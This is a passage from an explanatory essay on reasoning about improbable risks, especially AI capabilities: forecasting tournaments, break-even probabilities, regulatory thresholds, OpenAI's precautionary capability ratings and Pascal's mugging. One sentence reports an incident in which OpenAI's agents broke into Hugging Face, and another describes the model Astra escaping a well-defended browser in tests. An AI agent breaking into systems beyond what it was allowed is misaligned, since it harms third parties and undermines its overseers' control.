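Luck can easily hide such a small gain. After N questions, her expected lead is N times the gain, while the standard deviation of that lead is the square root of N times the variance per question. In a bell curve, 95% of outcomes lie above the point 1.645 standard deviations below the average. The required number of questions is therefore

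N = 1.645² × variance / gain²

Narayanan and Kapoor assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. Even a forecaster who knows every true probability will score well or badly depending on which events happen, and the variance of her logarithmic penalty is about 0.25 per question. Because the questions are different, the two forecasters' luck is unrelated, so their variances add up to 0.5. The formula then gives about two billion questions. The published figure of a hundred million is lower because it is 1/ε⁴, a rough calculation that leaves out the constants.

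If both forecasters answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels. They give identical answers to 99% of the questions, so those add nothing to the difference between their scores. The variance of the difference falls to about 0.000025 per question, the same as the gain, and the formula gives about 110,000 questions. That is slightly too low, because the accurate forecaster's lead grows slowly and occasionally drops sharply when an unlikely event happens, and an exact calculation gives about 140,000. Under the Brier score, asking both forecasters the same questions reduces the number needed from a trillion to roughly 80,000 by the same formula.

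The number of questions needed falls much further if they are all about improbable events. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1%, the minimum affects every question instead of one in a hundred. The gain and the variance both rise to about 0.0025. The formula then gives about 1,100 questions, and an exact calculation gives about 1,400.

Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to call this kind of overestimation "simply empirically undetectable", although 1,100 questions is far more than the 38 that have resolved in the XPT. Larger disagreements take fewer questions to settle. Suppose one forecaster always says 2.3% and another always says 8.6%, the two groups' figures for Olympiad gold. If one of them is right, that forecaster would have a 95% chance of being ahead after about 100 to 150 unrelated questions.

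AI questions are usually related to each other, so a real contest would need more questions. Even on ordinary questions, the less accurate forecaster often wins a short tournament. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* cites a 2023 estimate that in a tournament of 50 questions, a forecaster with a 50% level of random noise in her answers would beat a perfect one 24% of the time.

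Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring encourages people to exaggerate small risks. The logarithmic rule penalizes underestimates much more than overestimates, so they conclude that someone with a range of estimates in mind should report the higher end.

A forecaster gets the best expected logarithmic score by reporting the average of the probabilities she considers possible, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote. If she thinks the chance of an event is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%, that average is 2.55%. Many people would call a lower number her typical estimate, but reporting 5% to be safe would give her a worse expected score.

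### Questions between 10% and 90%

Superforecasters earned their reputation by forecasting events that were neither very likely nor very unlikely. According to *False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, the US intelligence tournaments used questions for which experts had put the chance of a "yes" answer between 10% and 90%. On more than 400 such questions, the superforecasting programme had Brier scores (lower is better) 25% to 70% below those of a control group, rival research teams and a prediction market for intelligence analysts.

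At the time, nobody had tested whether the same methods of choosing and training forecasters would work for much rarer events. Tetlock and his co-authors expected the benefit to shrink towards zero as events became rarer, but didn't know how quickly. The XPT has since provided a small test. Superforecasters gave probabilities below 10% to three of the four AI benchmark outcomes, and all three happened. Their low forecasts on other subjects did better, since many of those events didn't happen.

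Tetlock and his co-authors were replying to the risk analyst Nassim Nicholas Taleb and others, who had called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade" because it used tournaments to assess extreme risks. They answered that the programme was meant to help intelligence analysts give better answers to questions that would soon be settled, and had never tried to assess extreme risks. They thought this work was compatible with Taleb's aim of protecting society from catastrophes, because forecasters can make warnings more accurate while policymakers decide how many false alarms to accept.

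Rough curves based on earlier tournaments suggest that, to catch half of the real dangers, ordinary forecasters would raise a false alarm in 31% of harmless cases and superforecasters in 16%. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 possible AI threats are real. Both groups would catch 50 of them, but superforecasters would raise about 1,600 false alarms and ordinary forecasters about 3,100. To catch 99 of the 100, even superforecasters would raise about 8,900 false alarms. Better forecasters would therefore save a lot of wasted effort, but with dangers this rare, most of their warnings would still be false. The real figures could be worse, because the curves come from questions in the 10% to 90% range.

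Taleb's side rejected the compromise. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, argue that the chance of a loss exceeding some threshold says little about how large the loss will be. If X is the size of the loss and K is the threshold, the expected loss from events above the threshold is

K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from K upwards

The first term counts every such event as exactly as bad as the threshold. The integral adds the damage beyond the threshold and can be far larger than the first term when extreme events are relatively common.

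A forecaster can be well calibrated on the chance of a human-caused epidemic and still leave the expected death toll very uncertain. The experts' median for the yearly chance of one with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%. Counting each such epidemic as exactly 100,000 deaths gives an expected toll of 300 a year, but the true figure depends on how much less likely larger epidemics are. As an illustration, if each tenfold increase in deaths makes an epidemic about 32 times less likely, the expected toll is 900 a year. If it makes one only about three times less likely, the expected toll is about 170,000 a year, even with deaths capped at eight billion.

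Taleb and colleagues therefore want decisions to depend on the whole distribution of losses, especially the shape of its extreme end. This is a strong objection to treating a threshold forecast as a measure of harm, but it has less force for most capability claims. Whether a model can pass a ten-project test is a yes-or-no question, so the probability of a pass is the right thing to forecast. Their alternative also requires evidence about extreme events to estimate the shape of the distribution. Researchers have records of past pandemics and wars, but none of AI catastrophes.

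Someone who refuses to forecast rare events still has to decide which warnings to act on. Tetlock and colleagues point out that Taleb's side accepts that some claims of catastrophic risk are frivolous. Rejecting those claims requires judging them too improbable, even if nobody writes down a number. Without such a judgement, anyone could veto any new technology by describing a terrible enough outcome.

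The two sides also disagree about whether better estimates would change what governments do. Taleb and colleagues ask whether moving the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would matter in practice. Tetlock and his co-authors ask what a prudent US president would have done differently in autumn 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. Taleb's example raises the expected loss by about an eighth, which would alter few plans. A tenfold rise in the chance of a pandemic would justify many precautions that weren't worth their cost at 1%.

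## When is a low-probability risk worth explicit reasoning?

A president who would do the same thing at 1% and at 10% has no use for a better estimate of the chance of a pandemic. Explicit reasoning about a small probability means writing down a number, questioning it and perhaps paying for more evidence. This takes time and money, and it is worth doing when

q × G > C

where q is the chance that the reasoning will change a decision, G is the average gain when it does, and C is the cost of the reasoning. If a company would take a cheap precaution at any probability above 0.1%, and everyone involved puts the risk between 1% and 10%, then q is zero. The company should take the precaution and stop arguing about the number.

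### The break-even probability

Suppose the forecaster judging the three-month research claim works for a company that does research under contract. After the announcement and the failed short test, her estimate is 3.6%. If the model can do the work, the company will lose $200 million in business unless it prepares. Preparing costs $5 million and averts 80% of the loss. (These figures are illustrative.)

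Preparing costs $5 million and saves $160 million if the claim is true, but nothing if it is false. If p is the probability that the claim is true, preparing is worthwhile when p × $160 million is more than $5 million, or when p is above about 3.1%. In general, the break-even probability is the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it averts.

At 3.6%, the company should prepare, but the margin is small. Its expected cost is $6.4 million if it prepares, including the part of the loss it can't avert, and $7.2 million if it doesn't. A colleague who estimates 2.9% would decide against preparing, but the disagreement isn't worth weeks of argument. If 2.9% is the better estimate, preparing wastes only $360,000 on average.

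### What the truth is worth

Finding out whether the model can do the work is worth far more than settling that argument. At 3.6%, the company would spend $5 million to prepare. If it knew the truth first, it would prepare only if the claim was true, so there is a 96.4% chance that it would save the $5 million. Knowing the truth is therefore worth about $4.8 million, far more than the $200,000 cost of an inquiry.

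If the probability is below the break-even point, the company would not otherwise prepare, so learning the truth helps only if the claim is true. The gain is then $155 million, which is the $160 million averted minus the $5 million cost of preparing.

| Probability of the claim | Decision without an inquiry | Value of knowing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Don't prepare | $78,000 |
| 0.13% | Don't prepare | $200,000 |
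| 1% | Don't prepare | $1.6 million |
| 3.1% | Either | $4.8 million |
| 3.6% | Prepare | $4.8 million |
| 20% | Prepare | $4.0 million |
| 96% | Prepare | $200,000 |

Even an inquiry that always found the truth would not be worth $200,000 if the probability were below about 0.13%, or if it were above 96%, because the company would then almost certainly prepare anyway. The lower limit depends on the inquiry's price. An hour of an employee's time might cost $100, and would be worth spending on a one-in-a-million claim if it could settle the question.

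Real inquiries sometimes give the wrong answer. Suppose the $200,000 buys a thorough test that capable models fail 10% of the time and incapable ones pass 2% of the time. If the model passes, the estimate rises from 3.6% to 63%, and the company prepares. If it fails, the estimate falls to 0.4%, and the company doesn't. The test is worth about $4.2 million, nearly as much as one that is always right.

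The same company might learn nothing useful from a weaker test. If the estimate were 20% and capable models failed the test 40% of the time, a model's failure would lower the estimate only to 9%. The company would prepare regardless of the result, so it shouldn't pay for the test.

### What the calculation leaves out

The company could also wait. Independent researchers may settle the claim within months, at no cost to the company, and it could then prepare only if the claim is true. Waiting is cheaper than preparing now unless, if the claim is true, the chance that the damage happens before the company is ready is above 86%. So even when an improbable claim is worth preparing for, it may be better to wait before starting.

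Waiting for proof works less well when preparation takes a long time. If the company needs eighteen months to prepare and its clients would leave within six, waiting is almost the same as never preparing. The company may be able to start only the slow parts, such as renegotiating contracts, and cancel the rest if the claim proves false.

Some losses also do more harm than their dollar amount suggests. If losing $200 million would bankrupt the company, its owners would lose all its future profits too. Valuing those profits at another $200 million, and assuming the same share of the total loss is averted, would halve the break-even probability to 1.6%.

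An insurer that covers a hundred such companies faces a 96.4% chance of no claims and a 3.6% chance of a hundred, because all the losses depend on whether one model works. If the losses were independent, the insurer could expect three or four claims and would almost never face more than ten. Money set aside for ten claims would then almost always be enough, but it would fall far short of covering a hundred.

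A company should also consider similar claims together, because they may draw on the same budget or call for the same preparation. A hundred inquiries at $200,000 each would cost $20 million, and a company that can't afford them all should start with those that offer the largest expected gain per dollar. Now suppose one $5 million preparation would protect the company against twenty unrelated claims, each with a 0.5% chance of being true. No single claim justifies the expense, but the chance of about 9.5% that at least one is true does.

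### When waiting is already too late

Cryptography provides a clear case for acting early on an uncertain technology. Much of today's encryption depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time, but a large enough quantum computer could. A spy can record encrypted messages now and read them when such a machine exists.

Mosca's inequality, named after Michele Mosca of the University of Waterloo, says when this becomes a problem. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years an organisation needs to move to safer encryption, and z the number of years until the machine exists. The organisation is too late if

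x + y > z

Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for ten years and needs five years to change its encryption. If it starts now, the last record it sends under the old encryption will leave in year 5 and must stay secret until year 15. If a machine that can break that encryption arrives in year 12, records sent between years 2 and 5 will become readable too soon. To avoid this, the hospital would have had to start three years ago.

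Nobody knows z, so the hospital needs the probability that the machine will exist within x + y years. Mosca and Piani surveyed 26 experts for the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* and report a 28–49% chance within ten years and a 51–70% chance within fifteen. Their *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* gave 19–34% within ten years and, even on its higher estimate, only about 14% within five.

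The experts chose ranges rather than exact probabilities, so each pair of figures comes from a single set of answers. The lower figure averages the bottoms of the ranges, and the higher figure averages the tops. PostQuantum's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026), a critical review of the survey, points out that the middle range runs from 30% to 70%. With 26 respondents, the higher average would rise by about 1.5 percentage points if one person moved up to that range from the range below. The review also notes that no respondent was based in China and that several papers published after the survey closed lowered estimates of the hardware needed.

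Both sides have a commercial interest. Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses that evolutionQ, the company Mosca co-founded, sells quantum-safe products, and the reviewer runs a consultancy in the same field. This hardly matters for the hospital, because halving the survey's lower fifteen-year figure would still leave about 25%.

A much smaller probability could justify the same decision. If spending $5 million now would prevent a $200 million loss, the break-even probability would be 2.5%. If the hospital thought the machine had a 5% chance of arriving within fifteen years, it should therefore start immediately, even while believing that the machine has almost no chance of arriving in the next two years.

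For most AI capabilities, x is zero, because the harm starts when somebody uses the capability. The inequality then compares preparation time with arrival time. If preparing takes eighteen months, the contract research company should estimate the chance that any developer's model will be able to do the work by then, and not only the 3.6% chance for the announced model. The chance for any model is probably much higher, since the illustrative trend used earlier reaches three-month projects in about twenty months.

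### What other thresholds measure

Regulators often publish a threshold for acceptable risk. A 3.6% chance of an AI capability usually can't be compared directly with such a threshold, because the two measure different things.

British industrial safety practice sorts risks into three regions. According to Risktec, a safety consultancy, the usual upper limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. A risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues explain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that a risk between these limits is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable. This means a company must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

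Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) chose 1 in 1,000 because it was close to the risk that workers in dangerous jobs already faced. HSE never meant it as a normal level of risk. Its *ALARP "at a glance"* puts the average British worker's chance of a fatal accident below 1 in 100,000 a year. HSE also warns in its guidance on nuclear power that the limits for that industry don't apply in exactly the same way to others.

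*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects risk limits from several other fields. American aviation guidance allows a 1 in a billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. In the Dutch nuclear industry, the limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills ten people and 1 in a billion a year for one that kills a thousand. The limit is therefore ten thousand times lower for an accident that is a hundred times as deadly.

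| Threshold | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 a year | Upper limit on a worker's risk of death |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | Upper limit on a member of the public's risk of death |
| 1 in a million a year | Level below which an individual's risk of death is broadly acceptable |
| 1 in a billion per flight hour | Limit on failures that prevent continued safe flight and landing |
| 1 in a billion a year | Dutch limit on a nuclear accident that kills a thousand people |
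| 3.1% | Chance of an AI capability at which one invented company should spend $5 million |

To compare the company's 3.6% with the limits on individual risk, we have to multiply it by the chance of death if the capability is real. If the capability would give each member of the public an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year, the combined risk is 3.6 in a million per year, which falls in the middle region. But nobody actually faces this average risk, because the capability either doesn't exist and adds no risk, or exists and raises everyone's risk at once. The Dutch rule treats this kind of correlated harm more strictly.

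A de minimis rule ignores any risk below a fixed level, often one in a million. The period matters as much as the number, because one in a million over a 70-year lifetime is about 1 in 70 million per year. Teaching material from the Open University says that a one-in-a-million estimate is an upper bound, so the actual risk is probably much lower and could be zero. A forecaster's best guess of one in a million therefore describes a larger risk than a regulator's upper bound of the same size.

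Philosophers have proposed thresholds for deciding whether a possibility deserves any thought. Some argue that people should give moral consideration to an AI system if it has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being conscious. They chose this number to be generous to sceptics, since philosophers who accept such thresholds generally set them lower, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in ten quadrillion. A system that meets the threshold may still not be conscious, its interests may not outweigh anyone else's, and a particular action may be unlikely to harm it. If a system has a 1 in 40 chance of being conscious, and an action has a 1 in 40 chance of harming it if it is, the chance of harm is 1 in 1,600. That is below the threshold, so on this view people may ignore the risk, but only after considering it.

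### Thresholds for frontier AI

Koessler and colleagues separate three kinds of limit that a regulator or developer could use, but they don't propose a number for AI. A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model, and the EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ operations. Compute is easy to measure but a weak indicator of danger, so they recommend this threshold only for choosing which models to examine. A capability threshold is something a model can do that should trigger more safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm.

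They consider risk thresholds the best in principle, because these address harm directly. But since estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, they suggest using an acceptable level of risk to help choose capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds.

Suppose a government accepts an extra 1 in 10,000 chance a year of a major cyberattack from any one model. Suppose also that analysts estimate a model able to attack protected networks by itself would add a 1 in 1,000 chance a year without safeguards, and that good safeguards would prevent 95% of those attacks. With safeguards, the added risk would be 1 in 20,000, which is within the limit. The government could then require the safeguards for every model with that ability, and developers would only have to test for it.

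The limit can be evaded by dividing up the risk. If it applies separately to attacks on hospitals, banks and power stations, a model could pass each time and still pose a total risk of 3 in 10,000. American regulators dealt with this problem for rocket launches by replacing separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast with a combined limit of 100 in a million.

A developer also has a reason to give low estimates if high ones would delay its product. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors to judge different steps towards a biological attack, so that nobody can easily adjust the final estimate. They also favour having regulators check the estimates, though a regulator may not know enough about a model to do so.

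### Acting before there is proof

AI developers already act on capabilities they haven't confirmed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets High and Critical capability thresholds, each requiring stronger safeguards. In July 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* classed that product as High for biology and chemistry. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was the threshold. Fortune (2025) reported that Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such safeguards, which included refusing suspicious requests and sending some to experts for review.

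Later evidence suggests the danger was smaller than OpenAI feared. In the laboratory trial described in the previous section, LLMs from mid-2025 gave novices no measurable advantage. The trial didn't cover making a weapon, so it doesn't prove the alarm was false. It also doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to raise the alarm, since forecasters too had expected LLMs to help.

OpenAI applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests, which measure whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities, perform consistently and carry out an entire attack on a simulated network. The company considers good results on all three necessary for High capability but not sufficient, because the simulated networks lack active defences. It still treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, because it was the first model to pass all three.

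These tests are better at ruling a capability out than at confirming it. Suppose a High model would always pass all three, and a weaker one would pass all three a quarter of the time. Passing all three would then raise a 10% estimate to only 31%. Failing any of them would lower it to zero, provided the testers drew out the model's full ability.

OpenAI had judged the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, not consistent enough for High. On CVE-Bench, the test associated with consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and the new model scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts and could easily be due to chance. Any threshold will sometimes separate two models that are nearly the same, which is a good reason to strengthen safeguards gradually as models approach it.

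According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's blog post about the release was as careful as the system card. But the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that "hits" High for cybersecurity. A reader of his post would reasonably think OpenAI had confirmed the capability.

A stronger case for early action came in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in the model Astra. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

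Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra also found and used two previously unknown ones. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer. If OpenAI had waited for these results, it would have spent nearly a month developing a Critical model under weaker controls.

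### The price of false alarms

One confirmed alarm doesn't show how often such alarms are right, and acting early takes substantial resources. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. The company also stopped some training for two weeks, though mainly because of a separate incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

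Whether a precaution is worth its price depends on how likely the capability is and how much damage the precaution would prevent. Suppose a month of extra safeguards costs a developer $10 million, and that without them a model with the capability would have a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage. If the safeguards would prevent that damage, they save an average of $100 million when the model has the capability, so they are worth buying if the probability that it does is above 10%. A developer that acts at exactly 10% will raise nine false alarms for every real one, and that would be the right policy. "Cannot rule out" isn't a probability, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's estimate for Astra was above such a threshold.

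Safeguards can also cause some of the harm they are meant to prevent. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. If this delays defenders in fixing flaws and attackers cause another $10 million in damage, the break-even probability in the example rises to 20%. Koessler and colleagues warn that developers often ask only whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that is, and may set their thresholds too low.

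Warnings may also become less informative when they are issued often. After giving ChatGPT agent a precautionary High rating for biology, OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating, and by February 2026 it was routinely doing so for its recent models. Users can no longer tell from the label which of those models is more dangerous. The label would be more useful if OpenAI also published a probability and said what evidence would make it remove the label.

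Outsiders disagree about how much the label achieves. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision on ChatGPT agent as a model for other developers. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical blog post, objected that the security standard for High is too vague for outsiders to check whether OpenAI had met it. These views are compatible, because a developer can be right to act early even if it does too little.

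The case for acting before there is proof is strongest when the precaution is easy to reverse and the harm isn't. For example, a company can lift a pause within a day but can't undo the theft of a model. The case is weakest when the precaution itself does lasting damage, or when it will become clear whether the risk is real before any harm could occur.

### A triage procedure

A person with a list of improbable claims can sort them in the following order, spending only a few minutes on each unless it turns out to need more.

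1. **Name the decision.** Write down what the claim covers and what you would do differently if it were true. If the answer is nothing, stop.
2. **Find the break-even probability.** Divide the cost of the best precaution by the loss it would avert. Combine claims that the same precaution would cover.
3. **Check the time.** If preparation takes longer than the warning you expect, use the probability that the capability will exist by the time you could be ready.
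4. **Make a rough range.** If all of it is above the break-even probability, take the precaution unless waiting is safe. If all of it is far below, leave the claim alone. The contract research company's range of roughly 1% to 10% includes its 3.1% break-even point, so it should investigate.
5. **Buy the cheapest evidence that could change the decision.** Stop when the next inquiry costs more than it is worth. If the model fails the $200,000 test, the estimate falls to 0.4%, and a second test with unrelated errors is still worth about $430,000. If it fails that too, the estimate falls to 0.04%, and no inquiry at that price is worthwhile.
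6. **Decide when to look again.** Choose events that would reopen the question, such as a new model, a successful independent test or a cheaper precaution. Set a date as well, early enough to leave time to prepare.

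## Should a tiny chance of an enormous loss decide what we do?

The larger the possible loss, the lower the probability at which a precaution is worth its cost. If paying $5 would avert a loss of $5 quadrillion, the break-even probability is one in a quadrillion. Someone who wants the $5 can therefore make the payment seem worthwhile by describing a larger loss instead of giving better evidence. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything they could lose.

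### The mugger's offer

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal gives him a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping his word. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents, but raising the offer doesn't help at first, because Pascal doubts the mugger has that much money and so thinks he is much less likely to keep this promise.

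The mugger next claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will deliver whatever he promises at one in 10 quadrillion. Pascal values the money in his wallet at one happy day, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal can expect to gain 100 happy days on average in exchange for one, so he hands over the wallet.

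Pascal gives the mugger his wallet because he accepts four assumptions. He thinks twice as many happy days are twice as good, however large the number, and he always chooses the option with the highest expected value. He doesn't rule out the mugger's claim completely. He also considers a promise of 1,000 quadrillion days as likely to be kept as a promise of 10 quadrillion.

Pascal could have said that the larger promise was a hundred times less likely. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), the original version of the problem, shows why it is hard to keep lowering the probability as fast as the stakes rise. A stranger threatens to kill an enormous number of simulated people unless he gets $5. On a common formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its initial probability. But a short description can specify a huge number. In Yudkowsky's notation,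 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. Adding another arrow (^) takes only a few bits, so the stakes grow far faster than the probability shrinks.

In a later essay, *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that Bostrom's numbers are too small to cause real trouble. He would happily give a stranger's claim to magical powers less than a one in 10¹⁸ chance. Even 10¹⁰⁰ lives might not be enough to cause trouble, because if the mugger's story took 332 bits to describe, its initial probability would be about one in 10¹⁰⁰, which would cancel the stakes. The difficulty starts with numbers like a googolplex, which is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros, because nobody can plausibly claim that the story takes 10¹⁰⁰ bits to describe.

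A natural objection is that paying the mugger might be just as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them. Yudkowsky replies that the two probabilities would have to be almost exactly equal, because with stakes this large even a minute difference between them would outweigh $5.

### Lowering the estimate

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks the mistake is taking a very rough estimate literally. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) illustrates this with a website that ranks beers. The site in effect gives every beer ten imaginary reviews at the average score of 3.66. A beer with one five-star review therefore scores 3.78, while a beer with a hundred such reviews scores 4.88.

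Karnofsky applies the same idea to estimates of how much good an action would do. Suppose the value of a person's actions follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and somebody estimates that one action is worth X. If the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of s, the adjusted value is

X / (1 + s²)

Karnofsky supposes that the mugger's estimate is so rough that s equals X. The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1), which falls as the claim grows, from about 0.1 for a claim of 10 to about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000.

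This result depends on the error growing with the claim. If s stayed at 10, a claim of 1,000 would be worth 9.9. The result also depends heavily on the bell curve, which gives an action ten standard deviations above average a chance of only about one in 10²³. But some actions, such as developing a vaccine, have done far more good than most people's experience would lead them to expect. Karnofsky admits that the starting assumptions are hard to justify. With a deworming charity, for example, it isn't clear whether to start from the average for deworming charities, health charities or all charitable spending.

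GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that people should be more hesitant to act when they are less sure of the reasoning, even after they have adjusted the probability for that doubt. This fits common sense but risks counting the same doubt twice.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed lowering the probability in proportion to the number of people supposedly affected. Out of N people, only a few can ever decide the fate of all N, so before looking at any evidence, a person should put their chance of being one of them at roughly 1/N. Multiplying N lives by a probability of 1/N gives the same answer for every N, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

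Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty and describes a problem with it. Suppose the mugger says a googolplex lives are at stake and then opens a burning hole in the sky to prove his powers. Someone applying the penalty would still have to believe he is lying about the lives, because no evidence a human brain can take in would overcome such odds. She would also have to reject a new theory of physics that fitted every observation if it implied that our descendants could number a googolplex.

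Her actions would be more sensible than her beliefs. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is telling the truth, paying him saves about a billion lives in expectation, so she should pay while remaining almost certain that he is lying. Yudkowsky finds this suspicious but knows of no better rule and considers the problem unsolved. It is also odd to lower the probability of a claim because believing it would have awkward consequences. Bostrom's mugger offers all the happy days to Pascal alone, so the penalty has to count days of life as well as people.

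### Ignoring the improbable

Another approach is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) traces this idea to a letter Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714 and names the philosopher Monton as a recent defender. The approach matches how people live, since they don't usually plan their day around a one in a quadrillion chance.

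If we ignore outcomes below a certain probability, our decision can depend on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose a laboratory ignores anything less likely than one in a million. It puts the chance of a fatal accident at one in 100,000, which is high enough to count. If its analysts then list a hundred equally likely ways the accident could happen, each has a chance of one in 10 million, and the laboratory ignores them all.

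*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) adds that someone who ignores unlikely possibilities can't distinguish a small risk from a much smaller one, or a small chance of a bad outcome from an equal chance of a far worse one.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only those at the extreme ends. The hundred accidents then count together, because they all fall at the bad end and their combined chance is above the threshold. But under this rule, a 1.1 in a million chance of saving one life still beats a 0.9 in a million chance of saving eight billion. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule of this kind either lets some tiny probabilities dominate or produces circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

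### Limiting how bad things can get

A person could instead deny that value grows without limit. If no outcome can be more than, say, a trillion times as bad as losing $5, it isn't worth paying the mugger $5 to avoid a one in a quadrillion chance of harm, whatever he threatens.

A limit on how much losses can count has disturbing results. Suppose ten billion deaths are 99.9% as bad as anything can be. A 50.1% chance of ten billion deaths then counts as worse than a 50% chance of a trillion deaths, because the extra deaths add almost nothing. Yet dying seems as bad for the trillionth person as for the first.

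A limit on how good things can be also makes today's choices depend on distant events. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that someone could greatly improve the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty. If enough good things had already happened in remote galaxies, total value would be close to the limit, so helping these people would add almost nothing.

### Fifty thousand good trades

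These replies all have drawbacks, and Beckstead and Thomas show that no theory can avoid them entirely. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 99.9%. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
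|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Each trade looks excellent, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it recommends giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of something sufficiently better. They call it timid if it sometimes rejects a slightly lower chance of a larger prize, however much larger the prize is. A theory that is neither must rank each ticket above the one before it, but not the last above the first. Someone with these preferences might make all the trades, pay to get the first ticket back, and start again.

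Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million would accept 13,808 trades and refuse the next, even though it is just as attractive. By then she would have only a one in a million chance of surviving the night, so the threshold would hardly have protected her.

A limit on value works better here. If ten billion years of happy life are worth 99.95% of the maximum, she should stop after at most ten trades, when she still has a 99% chance of getting her years. The drawback is that she turns down a hundred billion years to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk.

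Karnofsky and Hanson could reply that nobody should believe the devil's probabilities. This is good advice about strangers with incredible offers, but we would still need to decide what to do if the probabilities are correct.

### Accepting the conclusion

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts that a tiny probability of a large enough benefit can be better than a modest benefit that is certain. Harris's *Summary* of the paper describes a choice between two charities. A £1,500 donation to the first buys mosquito nets and will probably save a life. The second hopes to simulate brains so that valuable life could continue almost indefinitely. It will very probably fail, but its expected value is higher. Most people would choose the nets, but Wilkinson thinks they may be wrong.

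He argues that avoiding this conclusion is worse than accepting it. We would have to decline attractive trades like the devil's, and our rankings could depend on events in ancient Egypt that we can't affect. We might also refuse to rank two options even though we know how we would rank them if we learned more. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends the argument about ancient Egypt against later objections.

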